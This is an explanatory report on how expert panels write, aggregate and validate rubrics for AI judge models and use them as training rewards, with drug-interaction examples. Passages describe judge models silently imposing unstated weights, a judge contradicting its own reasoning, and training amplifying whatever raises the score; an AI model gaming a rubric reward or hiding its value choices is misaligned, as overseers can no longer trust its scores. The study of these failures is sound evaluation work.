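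### When majorities contradict each other

Even a majority vote on yes-or-no questions can produce a contradiction. Suppose a reply passes only if it states the bleeding risk (criterion A) and says what to do if the patient has already taken ibuprofen (criterion B).

| | Criterion A | Criterion B | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | met | met | yes |
| Expert 2 | met | not met | no |
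| Expert 3 | not met | met | no |
| Majority | met | met | no |

Each of the three experts is consistent, but their majority votes conflict. For each criterion, a majority finds that the reply meets it, so the reply passes if the team combines the votes by criterion, even though two of the experts would fail it.

Legal scholars found this paradox in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of a defendant who is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. They also describe a vote with three conditions in which each person rejects a different one, so everyone opposes the conclusion even though a majority accepts each condition. A rubric with three required criteria could likewise pass a reply that every expert on the panel would fail.

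Teams that use judge models usually combine experts' votes criterion by criterion, perhaps without noticing that this is a choice. The judge marks each criterion separately, and its developers test it against the experts' majority verdict on each one. If the score is a sum of points and the team averages the experts' marks, the paradox doesn't arise, because averaging the marks on each criterion and then adding them gives the same result as averaging the experts' totals. The paradox can arise when the team takes a majority on each criterion or requires certain criteria to be met for a pass.

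*The doctrinal paradox* (2018) argues that a team can identify the best rule once it has a model of how experts err and a measure of performance. For example, the table shows how often a reply would pass if each of three experts marked each criterion correctly 80% of the time and all their errors were independent.

| The reply really meets | Majority on each criterion | Majority on the overall verdict |
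|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 80% | 70% |
| One criterion | 9% | 7% |
| Neither | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Voting on each criterion accepts more of the good replies but also a few more of the bad ones. A team that worries more about accepting dangerous advice than about rejecting good advice might prefer a vote on the overall verdict. However, an overall vote can reject a reply even when no single criterion has a majority against it, so the developer would not know what to fix.

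*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the paradox matters much in practice. For rubrics, the risk is clearly greater when a reply must meet many criteria than when it must meet only a few. Suppose three experts each find any given criterion met 90% of the time, independently, and a reply must meet all 11 criteria to pass. Then 73% of replies would pass if the experts took a majority vote on each criterion, but only 23% would pass if they voted on the overall verdict. Real experts tend to find the same faults in the same replies, so the actual gap should be smaller.

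List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts every combination of consistent individual views, counts all experts equally and treats all questions alike. They describe four workable ways around this, each with a trade-off.

- The experts can try to bring their views closer together. If they can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no, the majority's answers will match those of the person in the middle.
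- The group can give one person the authority to decide.
- It can give some questions priority and derive the rest from them, as when votes on the criteria determine the verdict.
- It can endorse only answers with very strong support, and leave the others open.

The last option requires a high level of agreement. With k questions, the answers are sure to be consistent only if more than (k − 1)/k of the group supports each one. Eleven criteria and an overall verdict make 12 questions, so more than 11/12 of the group (about 91.7%) must support each answer, which means a panel of nine would have to be unanimous. Delphi studies commonly use a 70% threshold.

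*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) reports that Kornhauser and Sager, who first described the paradox in courts, admitted that they did not clearly understand how a court should proceed. A team writing a rubric is in a better position than a court because it can choose its rule before it sees any replies.

### Conflicting weights

Experts can agree on every verdict and still choose different winners. Suppose output X scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.4 on caution, and output Y scores 0.6 and 0.8. If accuracy has weight w and caution has the rest, the totals are:

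X = 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

Y = 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.2w

X wins only if 0.7w is greater than 0.4, which means that accuracy must carry more than 4/7 (about 57%) of the weight.

| Weight on accuracy | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Y |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.66 | X |

An expert who gives accuracy a weight of 0.5 chooses Y, and a colleague who gives it 0.7 chooses X. Averaging their weights gives 0.6, and X wins by 0.70 to 0.68. Averaging can also overrule a majority. If two experts use 0.5 and a third uses 0.8, the average is again 0.6 and X wins, although two of the three prefer Y.

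If the rubric has no weights, the judge model may apply its own without disclosing them, which *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* calls "silent value completion". To test for this, the researchers told six openly downloadable models which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, so the models didn't have to assess the answers themselves. The instructions allowed a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer was better on some criterion, the judge had to answer that the result was undetermined.

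All six models judged correctly every time when one answer was better throughout or the two were equal. When each answer was better on something, they chose a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases. Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. All 577 choices that stayed the same favoured the answer that was better on more criteria. This amounts to giving every criterion equal weight, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden.

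Models that reason before answering showed the fault only twice in 9,720 judgements. They can follow a rule for trade-offs, but rubrics often don't include one. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves without such a rule, it chose a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts, and in 119 of them (30% of the 400) it did not state the premise behind its choice. With an explicit rule, it chose no winners in the same 400 conflicts. The required output format also changed, so the rule may not explain the entire difference.

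An explicit rule does not help if the judge overlooks the conflict. The researchers also tested pairs of real answers where four people agreed that each answer was better in some respect. Under the same rule, GPT-6.1-sol still chose a winner in 16 of 45 valid trials. In all 16, it applied the rule correctly to its own assessment, which rated one answer at least as good as the other on every criterion.

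A team can often settle a comparison without agreeing on exact weights. For example, output X might beat output Y at every accuracy weight from 0.6 to 0.8. If the experts accept only weights in that range, X wins. If they accept anything from 0.5 to 0.7, X may win at some weights but not others, and the result is then "undetermined". *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tested this approach on 30,425 comparisons that people had judged on four criteria. Requiring the winner to be at least as good on every criterion settled 78.0% of them. Letting each criterion's weight vary between 0.2 and 0.4 settled 80.5%. The extra verdicts were less reliable, since they contradicted the person's overall preference 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for those settled by the stricter rule.

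Experts who can't give caution a numerical weight may still be able to choose between two replies. The same researchers inferred the acceptable weights of 80 people from up to four such choices each. No set of weights fitted the choices of two people, who may have been applying a rule that a weighted sum cannot express. For the others, the inferred weights settled some additional comparisons, but 16 of the 106 new verdicts that could be checked were wrong, so four choices are evidently too few to replace a discussion about weights.

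### Gates and coverage thresholds

A weighted sum cannot express a gate, a rule that sets the whole score to zero if a reply makes a specified error. The reply that met all three positive criteria but also called ibuprofen safe with warfarin scored 0.38 under HealthBench's method. With a gate on that false reassurance, it would score zero. *GAPS* applies this rule to any critical error, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, but only deducts points for lesser faults.

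Gates are a good way to settle disputes about weights when the experts agree that nothing could make up for a certain error. One drawback is that they magnify marking mistakes. If a rubric has three gates and the judge model wrongly triggers each in 2% of sound replies, nearly 6% of sound replies will score zero (1 − 0.98³ = 0.059). The VERA-MH clinicians had a similar problem, because a different answer to a single item could move a rating from best to worst.

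The second cost is political, because adopting every gate that any expert proposes gives each expert a veto, and a chatbot may then have to satisfy the strictest expert on every subject. The team could reasonably require much stronger support for a gate than for an ordinary criterion, along with a specific harm that the gate is meant to prevent.

A coverage threshold requires a reply to meet a certain number of criteria but does not specify which. Zheng and colleagues set theirs at 10 out of 30, and a reply that reaches it earns:

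credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21

A reply that meets nine criteria scores 0, one that meets 10 scores 0.05, and one that meets 20 scores 0.52. On average, the 11 models tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but the threshold lowered their scores to between 17.8% and 32.9%. In 2,608 of the 27,500 results, a model met eight or nine criteria and received no credit.

This approach lets experts disagree about which criteria matter most, since replies with different strengths can all pass. Zheng and colleagues also wanted to stop models from passing with generic points alone, such as disclaimers. Only about 1% of the replies that reached the threshold contained nothing specific to the case.

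The choice of ten is harder to defend. Ten is the rounded average number of criteria that physicians' answers met, but the median was nine, so at least half of those answers would have scored zero. Because all the criteria count equally, a threshold also needs separate rules that fail any answer with an omission no expert would excuse.

### Adjudicators and published evidence

A team can also let a named person decide whatever the panel leaves open, which is quick and gives consistent answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, adopting one person's views can even be the only rule that always produces complete and consistent answers. This holds under three conditions: the questions are sufficiently connected, the group's answer to each question must depend only on the votes on that question, and the group must accept whatever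 everyone accepts.

The obvious drawback of using an adjudicator is that their outlook becomes the standard. A different psychiatrist would have produced a different rule about reminding users that they are talking to an AI. List and Pettit suggest limits, such as letting the authority decide only when the votes conflict and allowing an appeal if enough members object. The adjudicator should also write down the reasons for each decision, so that the next person in the role does not have to start again.

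Published evidence might seem a more neutral basis for settling disagreements. *GAPS* uses an automated agent to write criteria on lung cancer from a clinical guideline and the research behind it. For each question, the agent specifies the patients, treatment, alternative and outcome, then searches for guidelines, systematic reviews, randomised trials and observational studies, in that order. If it finds too little, it broadens the search. When sources conflict, it records the conflict and prioritises stronger evidence from similar patients. Every criterion has a citation, so a doctor who objects to one can dispute the cited source rather than a colleague's opinion.

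Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, kept physicians in charge of writing the criteria but linked each medical claim to a passage in a specific version of a document. They ranked guidelines and regulators' safety documents above professional consensus statements, and those above textbooks. The cited evidence also had to apply to the patient's age, condition and test method. When a guideline changes, the links can be used to find every criterion that depends on it, which would be very hard for criteria that came from a vote.

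Even with this evidence, independent experts still had to use their judgement to resolve conflicts between guidelines. When physicians marked replies against the finished criteria, they agreed least with the reference verdict on whether a reply had applied the evidence properly, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.69 for individual physicians. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that, because most of their sources were Chinese, replies based on equivalent international guidance may have lost credit.

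Evidence also leaves open much of what a rubric has to decide. *GAPS* excludes cases without adequate evidence, which may be the ones where experts most need a ruling. It criticises the arbitrary weights in HealthBench, yet its own formula needs weights for essential, desirable and optional content, which no clinical trial can supply. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, ten models averaged only 0.165 on stating the relevant rule and naming a source for it, partly because they hadn't been asked to name sources. Whether a chatbot should name sources unprompted depends on what counts as a good answer, which medical evidence can't settle.

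A guideline might contain a recommendation on whether chatbots should suggest paracetamol, but guideline groups often settle such questions by vote, perhaps using the Delphi method. Citing the guideline may therefore only replace one panel's vote with another's.

### Separate rubrics and simulated juries

If a dispute comes from different schools of thought, the team can write a rubric for each. The two pharmacists who disagree about paracetamol might share every other criterion, and the team would report a score for each rubric. A reply that passes both needs no further debate. If a reply passes only one, the developer can see which professional view they would adopt by accepting it. The team has to maintain and test both rubrics, though, and should check that several experts hold each view before treating it as a school of thought.

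Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, keep individual views without writing separate rubrics. They train a model on data labelled by people from different groups to predict how each person would judge a new item. The developer then chooses the makeup of the jury. For medicines advice, a jury of 12 might have six pharmacists, three doctors and three patients. The system repeatedly draws juries with that makeup, predicts each juror's verdict and averages each jury's verdicts, then reports the median of these averages. If three draws gave averages of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.75, the result would be 0.58. The developer can also see how the jurors' predicted verdicts differ.

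The advantage is that the developer has to choose openly whose opinions count, whereas an ordinary average counts whoever happened to label the data. But the developer still has to justify that choice, because the method doesn't. The system also needs enough verdicts from each person to predict their next one. A panel of three psychiatrists is too small to fill a varied jury, and the system may mispredict how the experts would judge a rare emergency.

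A simpler option is to record the share of experts who say that a reply meets a criterion. If seven of nine pharmacists say it does, the team stores 0.78 instead of "met", so a five-to-four split looks different from a unanimous verdict. The team should also keep each expert's verdict and reason, because the reasons for a split can't be recovered from the number.

### One standard or several

List and Pettit describe a tension between a group's duty to be consistent and its duty to respond to its members' views. Teams that write rubrics face the same tension, and there are strong arguments for putting either duty first.

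One argument for a single standard is that each patient receives only one reply. A chatbot either suggests paracetamol or does not, and two patients who ask the same question can fairly expect the same advice. Someone is also accountable for a single rule, and patients and doctors can get it changed, while nobody is responsible for a 60–40 split. Some dissent is also simply error. If two of nine pharmacists overlook a dangerous interaction, recording their verdicts as a minority view would treat a mistake as a legitimate opinion, and a model that learned from those verdicts might repeat it.

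Dissent is worth preserving because the minority may be right. Medicine has abandoned many treatments that most doctors once supported, and a rubric that stores only the majority's verdict omits the objection that might have prompted a second look. Scale makes this worse, because a popular chatbot may apply one panel's narrow majority verdict to millions of people who have no way of knowing that the experts were divided, whereas a patient who doubts one pharmacist can ask another. A judge model trained only on majority verdicts can also be overconfident, because those verdicts don't distinguish a five-to-four question from a settled one.

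Whether to apply a single rule or keep experts' separate views may depend on the criterion. A single rule is easiest to defend when the dispute is about a fact or a serious and immediate danger, and separate views when competent professionals would give patients different but acceptable advice. Keeping the individual verdicts is useful in either case, because a team can calculate a majority from them later but can't recover them from a combined verdict.

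## Testing whether a finished rubric measures what experts meant

A finished rubric can fail in three ways. Other experts may reject its criteria, or accept them but apply them differently. They may also accept the criteria and apply them alike, yet find that the highest-scoring reply is not the best one. A rubric with this last fault lacks validity, meaning it does not measure what its writers intended.

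For example, most pharmacists would endorse all four lines of the rubric for the ibuprofen question, and two of them would probably mark a given reply identically. But a reply that buries the bleeding warning at the end can still get a perfect score.

### What PRBench's experts agreed on

PRBench, the benchmark of legal and financial tasks, has unusually good evidence on whether experts endorse its criteria and apply them the same way. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and software checked the criteria against the drafting rules. Akyürek and colleagues then asked independent experts whether each of the 19,356 criteria was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and the experts accepted 93.9% of them.

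This rate is high for a single criterion, but it implies that reviewers would often object to some part of a whole rubric. The median legal rubric has 17 criteria. If objections fell at random, a reviewer would accept all 17 only 34% of the time (0.939<sup>17</sup>), so about two-thirds of such rubrics would contain at least one criterion that a fellow expert rejects.

Reviewing criteria one by one also gives the reviewer nowhere to record that one is missing. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had three experts examine whole rubrics from other benchmarks for eight kinds of fault in *RIFT*. Of the human-written rubrics, 47.4% had no criterion for something the task required, and 63.2% graded the wrong thing or were needlessly strict. The model-generated rubrics had that second fault less often (20.0%), but more of them used subjective terms without explaining them (86.7%, compared with 52.6%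 of the human-written ones). The percentages for the human-written rubrics are all multiples of 1/19, so that sample probably contained only 19 rubrics.

An expert may agree that everything a criterion asks for matters and still dislike how it scores replies. In a sample task from PRBench, the user asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock, and one criterion gives 10 points for stating all four steps on a list. A reply that states three of the steps gets zero points for that criterion, the same as a reply that states none.

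The evidence that experts apply the criteria alike is the kappa of 0.589 between two experts marking the same replies. If replies met about half of the criteria, that kappa would mean the two experts gave the same verdict 79% of the time and differed on three or four criteria in a rubric of 17. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and the team chose o4-mini because it cost less. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse, at 0.535.

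The 93.9% and the 0.589 are compatible because two lawyers can agree that a reply should explain a legal risk but disagree about whether a single vague sentence explains it. Some of these differences will cancel out when the points are added up, so the totals may be more consistent than the individual verdicts. But if one expert is generally more lenient, that difference will not cancel out.

Neither figure shows whether the totals are right. To test that, the team would have to ask lawyers who had never seen the rubric which of two replies they would rather send to a client, then check whether that reply had the higher total.

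### Agreement without validity

Graders can all apply a criterion identically even though it measures the wrong thing. For example, they would rarely disagree about whether a reply contains the word "bleeding", but a reply that says "don't worry about bleeding" would pass. A team that rewrites its criteria only to increase agreement may therefore make the rubric worse.

*Agreement Without Alignment*, from October 2026, tested this risk with five judge models from three companies. An editor model rewrote the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human verdicts. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other parts, chosen at random. The experiment took 129,770 requests to the judges.

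On news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, and rewriting the randomly chosen parts produced almost none of this gain. But the judges' agreement with experts did not detectably change. Their rank correlation with the experts' average ratings changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a set of chat replies, neither kind of agreement changed reliably. The HealthBench result is weak evidence because the editor rewrote only five of the 34 consensus criteria, and these applied to 15% of the items.

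This probably happened because the editor had to choose between readings of an ambiguous criterion, like EvalGen's "no hashtags", without knowing which one the experts meant. The paper sensibly recommends using disagreement among judges to find ambiguous wording, and a few human verdicts to decide what that wording should mean.

Judges can also agree because they have all missed the same thing. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a model-written investor pitch for a company selling after-school tutoring in China. China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 9.3, with praise for its formatting and growth figures.

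Song and colleagues then used a method they call MERG, in which each judge writes down relevant knowledge about the subject, lists its possible biases and writes a rubric for the task before scoring. With MERG, Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. The judges agreed less than before, but two of the three had identified serious faults.

The effect differed between fields. The correlation between judges rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, where professionals share written standards, and fell by 0.06 in literature, with finance and politics in between. This fits the idea that knowledge increases agreement when judges have an accepted standard to recall, and otherwise brings out differences of taste. Across all tasks, however, the correlation fell from 0.643 to 0.426 for one model's outputs and from 0.667 to 0.529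 for another's. Pooled correlations can fall even when those within most fields rise, but Song and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

They read the overall drop in agreement as proof that the earlier consensus was shallow. But the judges may have disagreed more simply because each wrote its own rubric under MERG, whereas they had originally shared one. People with different rubrics would also disagree more. In a further test, merely giving the judges the same five headings raised their correlation from 0.22 to 0.54 for one model's outputs and from 0.25 to 0.70 for the other's. The study had no human verdicts, so we can't tell whether the judges' scores became more accurate overall.

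### Which criteria judge models dispute

An average kappa can hide a few criteria that hardly work. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark reports from three AI research systems against 931 criteria that AI researchers had written for 65 questions. Kappa over all the criteria was 0.53, but the judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria for critical analysis, compared with 14% to 15% of those for listing items or for depth.

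The worst criterion in their tests came from chemistry exams that people had already graded. It was for partially explaining the link between potential energy and ionisation energy; a separate criterion was for explaining it fully. Gemini matched the human grader on only 5 of 32 answers (kappa = −0.385) and tended to give credit where the human had given none.

The exam's point values suggest why. A full explanation was worth about two points and a partial one about one, so the graders probably ticked "partial" only when they had not ticked "full". If so, they were following an unwritten rule. Gemini marked each criterion separately and as worded, and a full explanation does contain a partial one. Adding "but not fully" to the "partial" criterion might fix most of the problem.

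Disagreements about single criteria matter more when comparing individual outputs than when ranking systems overall. Both judges put the three research systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 questions, and about 11 would match by chance. They did better at picking the best system, agreeing 57% of the time against 33% by chance. In Song and colleagues' study, the judges' rankings of 32 models had a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual outputs had a correlation of 0.72. The models ranged from raw, untuned ones to strong reasoners, so they were easy to rank. A rubric that can rank models may therefore still be too unreliable for choosing the better of two similar replies, which is what training with a rubric requires.

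The absolute scores were even less stable. OpenAI's research system scored 0.620 with Claude as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini, so with a pass mark of 0.7 it would have failed under Claude and passed under Gemini.

### Rubrics that models write for themselves

A team might hope to skip the experts if a model could write a rubric and apply it reliably. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, wrote criteria for several writing tasks, then scored outputs using both their own criteria and the rubrics that people had written for the same tasks. The results for two of the tasks were very different.

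| Comparison | Everyday dialogue | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A model with itself, with and without examples (own rubric, correlation) | 0.57 to 0.89 | 0.25 to 0.71 |
| Different models (Llama's rubric, intraclass correlation) | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.02 to 0.19 |
| Models with people (human rubric, correlation) | 0.77 to 0.82 | −0.09 to 0.30 |

On dialogue, the models were fairly consistent and agreed well with people. On biomedical summaries, a model could be moderately consistent with itself while other models using the same rubric gave almost unrelated scores. A team that tested only whether its judge repeats its own scores would miss this disagreement.

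The models are old, and newer ones probably know more biomedicine. The low figures may also be partly due to the summaries being similar in quality, which makes them hard for anyone to rank. Still, the results give no reason to trust a model's own rubric in a specialist field without checking it against expert verdicts.

### How autograders compare with expert grades

Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND compared a judge's scores with experts' overall grades in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), a comparison that PRBench's figures don't include. They used four sets of material that people had already graded. They gave the judge the whole rubric in one request, had it apply the rubric in parts, or had a model elaborate the rubric first. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error on a common scale, where 0 means a perfect match with the human grades.

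| Material | Whole rubric | Marked in parts | Elaborated rubric | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.159 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.436 | – |
| Records of an agent ordering DNA | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | – |

The plain rubric did best or nearly best throughout. It also did better than the non-experts, though only three of them graded each kind of material. After allowing for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's advantage was statistically significant for the essays but not for the biology answers.

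The poor results for the essays and the harmful requests show that a model's breakdown of a standard can lose what the experts meant. In both cases, a model had split the rubric into parts, and an algorithm had set the weights using 85 examples also written by models. The results don't show that marking expert-written criteria separately, as HealthBench does, would have the same problem. The biology rubrics were already lists of items, and the effect of marking them item by item depended on the judge. It made GPT-4.1 slightly worse but cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, from 0.263 to 0.155.

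A judge can have a low average error without being able to tell good essays from bad. If most essays deserve a middling grade, a judge that gives every essay that grade will have a small error. A test of validity should therefore also check whether the judge ranks outputs as experts do.

The human grades in such comparisons need checking too. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated models' health answers. "Reliability" in the title refers to whether the answers can be trusted, not whether the raters agree. In 22 of the studies, only one or two people rated the answers, and in 51 all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Only two studies used an established, validated instrument.

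Researchers also used the same word for different things, so "usefulness" could mean relevance, completeness or clarity depending on the study. Five studies did not define their measures, and only 12 assessed whether an answer might cause harm. Authors most often reported the subjectivity of their raters as a limitation. A rubric that matches ratings like these may have reproduced the habits of two doctors in one department.

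### A test protocol

To test a rubric for questions about drug interactions, a team needs replies that were not used to write or revise the criteria, perhaps five replies from different models to each of 40 new questions. Some of the replies should be close in quality, because almost any rubric can separate an excellent reply from a terrible one.

Three pharmacists who had no part in creating the rubric assess these replies before seeing it. Each pharmacist compares pairs of replies to the same question and says which one she would rather a patient received and whether either is unsafe. She doesn't know which model wrote them or how the judge scored them. Because both replies answer the same question, easy questions on which every reply scores well can't make the rubric look better than it is.

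A month later, the pharmacists judge some of the pairs again before seeing the rubric. They and the judge model then use the rubric to mark the replies. The results might look like these, which are invented. Guessing would give 50%.

| Comparison | Same reply preferred |
|---|---|
| A pharmacist's blind choices, a month apart | 90% |
| Two pharmacists' blind choices | 80% |
| The judge's totals and the pharmacists' totals | 85% |
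| The pharmacists' totals and their own blind choices | 62% |

Here the pharmacists are consistent and the judge applies the rubric much as they do, so the problem is in the rubric. The team should look at the pairs where the totals and the blind choices differ and ask the pharmacists what the criteria or weights leave out. If the last figure were 78% and the judge matched the pharmacists' totals only 60% of the time, the team should try another judge before changing any criteria.

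If experts give ratings instead of choosing between replies, inconsistency in those ratings limits how closely any rubric can match them. If rating errors are random, the highest expected correlation between rubric scores and ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. For the three psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies, single-rater reliability was 0.269, so even a perfect rubric would correlate at only about 0.52 with one psychiatrist's ratings and 0.72 with the average of all three. A correlation of 0.5 could therefore be nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on how reliable the ratings are.

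In the next test, someone outside the rubric team takes 60 replies that the pharmacists approved and plants one serious fault in each, such as a wrong dose, a false reassurance or a missing warning. An outsider does this because the rubric team would tend to choose faults it had already thought of. The judge scores both versions, and every altered reply should fail. Even if all 60 do, the true miss rate for faults of this kind could be as high as 5%, at the 95% confidence level.

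Some altered replies should contain only harmless rewording, to check that the score stays the same. Others should mention every required item but give muddled advice, to check that they don't get full marks. Negatively worded criteria need their own test cases. In a trial for *Agreement Without Alignment*, one HealthBench criterion was met only if the reply did not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply made up entirely of questions did not meet the criterion, but then marked it as met.

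The team also recruits a second panel, preferably from other workplaces, to write its own rubric for ten of the questions without seeing the first panel's rubric. The team then scores the same replies with both rubrics. If the two rubrics give the higher score to the same reply about as often as two pharmacists agree on which reply is better, it mattered little who sat on the original panel. If the rubrics often differ, the team should present its scores as reflecting one panel's standard. This check would also be useful for VERA-MH, whose alpha of 0.77 came from clinicians with a single employer.

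The team should decide what counts as a pass on each test before it sees the results. At three minutes per reply, each pharmacist would need about ten hours to mark all 200 with the rubric, which is little compared with the effort of writing the criteria. Holding back some of the blind choices and planted errors would let the team test the rubric again once a model trains against it, since some faults appear only then.

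## Using expert criteria as a reward in training

A rubric can pass every test its writers set and still fail once it is used to train a model. The replies in those tests come from models that had not been trained to score well on it. During training, a model may write hundreds of thousands of replies, and whatever raises the score becomes more common, including features no expert would want.

### The training loop

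Most studies of rubric rewards use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes a group of replies to one question, often 8 or 16, and the judge model's rubric scores become the rewards. The method then compares each reply with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage slightly more likely and those with a negative advantage slightly less likely, then moves on to the next question. Suppose a model writes four replies to the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen, and the team scores them with the original four-line rubric.

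| Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding, names paracetamol, says to ask a pharmacist | 1.00 | +1.36 |
| Warns of bleeding and names paracetamol | 0.69 | +0.48 |
| Says only "ask your pharmacist" | 0.31 | −0.57 |
| Warns of bleeding and names paracetamol, but calls the combination safe | 0.06 | −1.27 |

Only score differences within the group affect training. If none of the four replies had mentioned the pharmacist, the 5 points for that advice would have had no effect, so a criterion can't improve the model until at least one reply meets it. The advantage also applies to the whole reply. If the best reply happens to include a paragraph on back exercises, training makes that paragraph more likely too, although it earned no points.

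### Rubrics written from reference answers

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, averaging 7.5 criteria each, from a reference answer to each question. Experts did not write the criteria for either set, and the reference answers stood in for their supervision.

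One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The dose in the reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents, so the rubric makes that dose an essential criterion. A judge model can easily check for it, but if the reference answer is wrong, the rubric will reward answers that repeat the mistake.

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of producing the reward. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds the weights, which are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a listed pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge reads the reply alongside the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10.

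The implicit version did better overall. A judge that considers all the criteria together can give a low score to an otherwise complete reply that is ruined by one error, which a fixed sum may miss. But the team can no longer trace a low reward to a particular criterion, and the judge may not follow the weights the experts agreed on. A panel that spent three rounds settling those weights might reasonably prefer the explicit sum, even if it performs somewhat worse.

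The rubrics helped either way. On HealthBench, the implicit version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on the judge's overall rating without a rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

### Whether expert authorship pays

If model-written criteria can train another model as well as experts' criteria do, a team could save its experts much work. Gunjal and colleagues tested this with 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 for evaluation. The model trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Models trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubrics were written from reference answers and 32.0% when they were written without them.

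The difference between 34.8% and 35.9% is small enough to be chance, so an expert's own answer may be about as useful for training as her list of criteria. That would matter to a team with little expert time, since most pharmacists can write a good answer faster than a good rubric. The result doesn't show that experts are unnecessary, because the reference answers may contain much of what an expert would have put in a rubric.

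In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* by Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), a model trained on human-written rubrics scored higher on seven of nine measures than one trained on rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for the same prompts. The prompts were general requests and problems in science and mathematics. On the scientific problems, for example, the model trained on human-written rubrics scored 39.2 and the other scored 37.1.

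Some of this advantage may have come from longer replies. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares replies with those of another model, the win rates were 46.4% with human-written rubrics and 39.5% with synthetic ones. After a correction for length, they were 28.0% and 28.2%. The untrained model's corrected rate was also 28.2%, so neither set of rubrics improved the win rate once length was accounted for.

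*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2026) removes people from the process altogether. The model in training writes eight replies to a question. A frozen copy of the original model combines them into a single answer and writes at least five yes-or-no criteria describing it. GPT-4o then marks the eight replies against these criteria, and each reply's reward is the share it meets.

They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 HealthBench conversations. For two of the three, the self-written criteria worked about as well as the physicians'. This is surprisingly good, because physicians also wrote the test's rubrics, which should have favoured the models trained on physicians' criteria.

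Small models have many general lessons to learn, however, and anyone can write criteria for those. Jayalath and colleagues give an example about mild hypertension, where the criteria include suggesting diet and exercise, recommending a healthcare provider and using an empathetic tone. Each criterion counts equally, so giving an unwarranted diagnosis lowers the score no more than sounding cold. The criteria also depend on what the model already knows. If none of the eight replies mentions an interaction between two drugs, the combined answer will probably omit it too. The comparison shows that physicians' criteria added little for two small models, but it doesn't show whether they would help a strong model that has already learned to recommend seeing a doctor.

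Bansal, Amer and colleagues (October 2026) tried to make the most of limited expert time in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a model to rewrite questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts at the investment company Vanguard graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the question's meaning, keeping names and other key details, being specific, and being well formed. Before training, the team checked the judge's scores against the experts' grades.

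| Reward used in training | Answer among the top three passages |
|---|---|
| None (original question) | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail on retrieval | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval score | 71.9% |
| Graded retrieval score plus the rubric | 73.6% to 74.0% |

The model learned little from pass-or-fail rewards because the eight rewrites in a group usually all passed or all failed. Rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups, compared with about 44% when the team combined graded retrieval with the rubric. Adding the rubric gave a gain of about two percentage points over graded retrieval alone, and two judge models not used in training also rated the resulting answers slightly higher.

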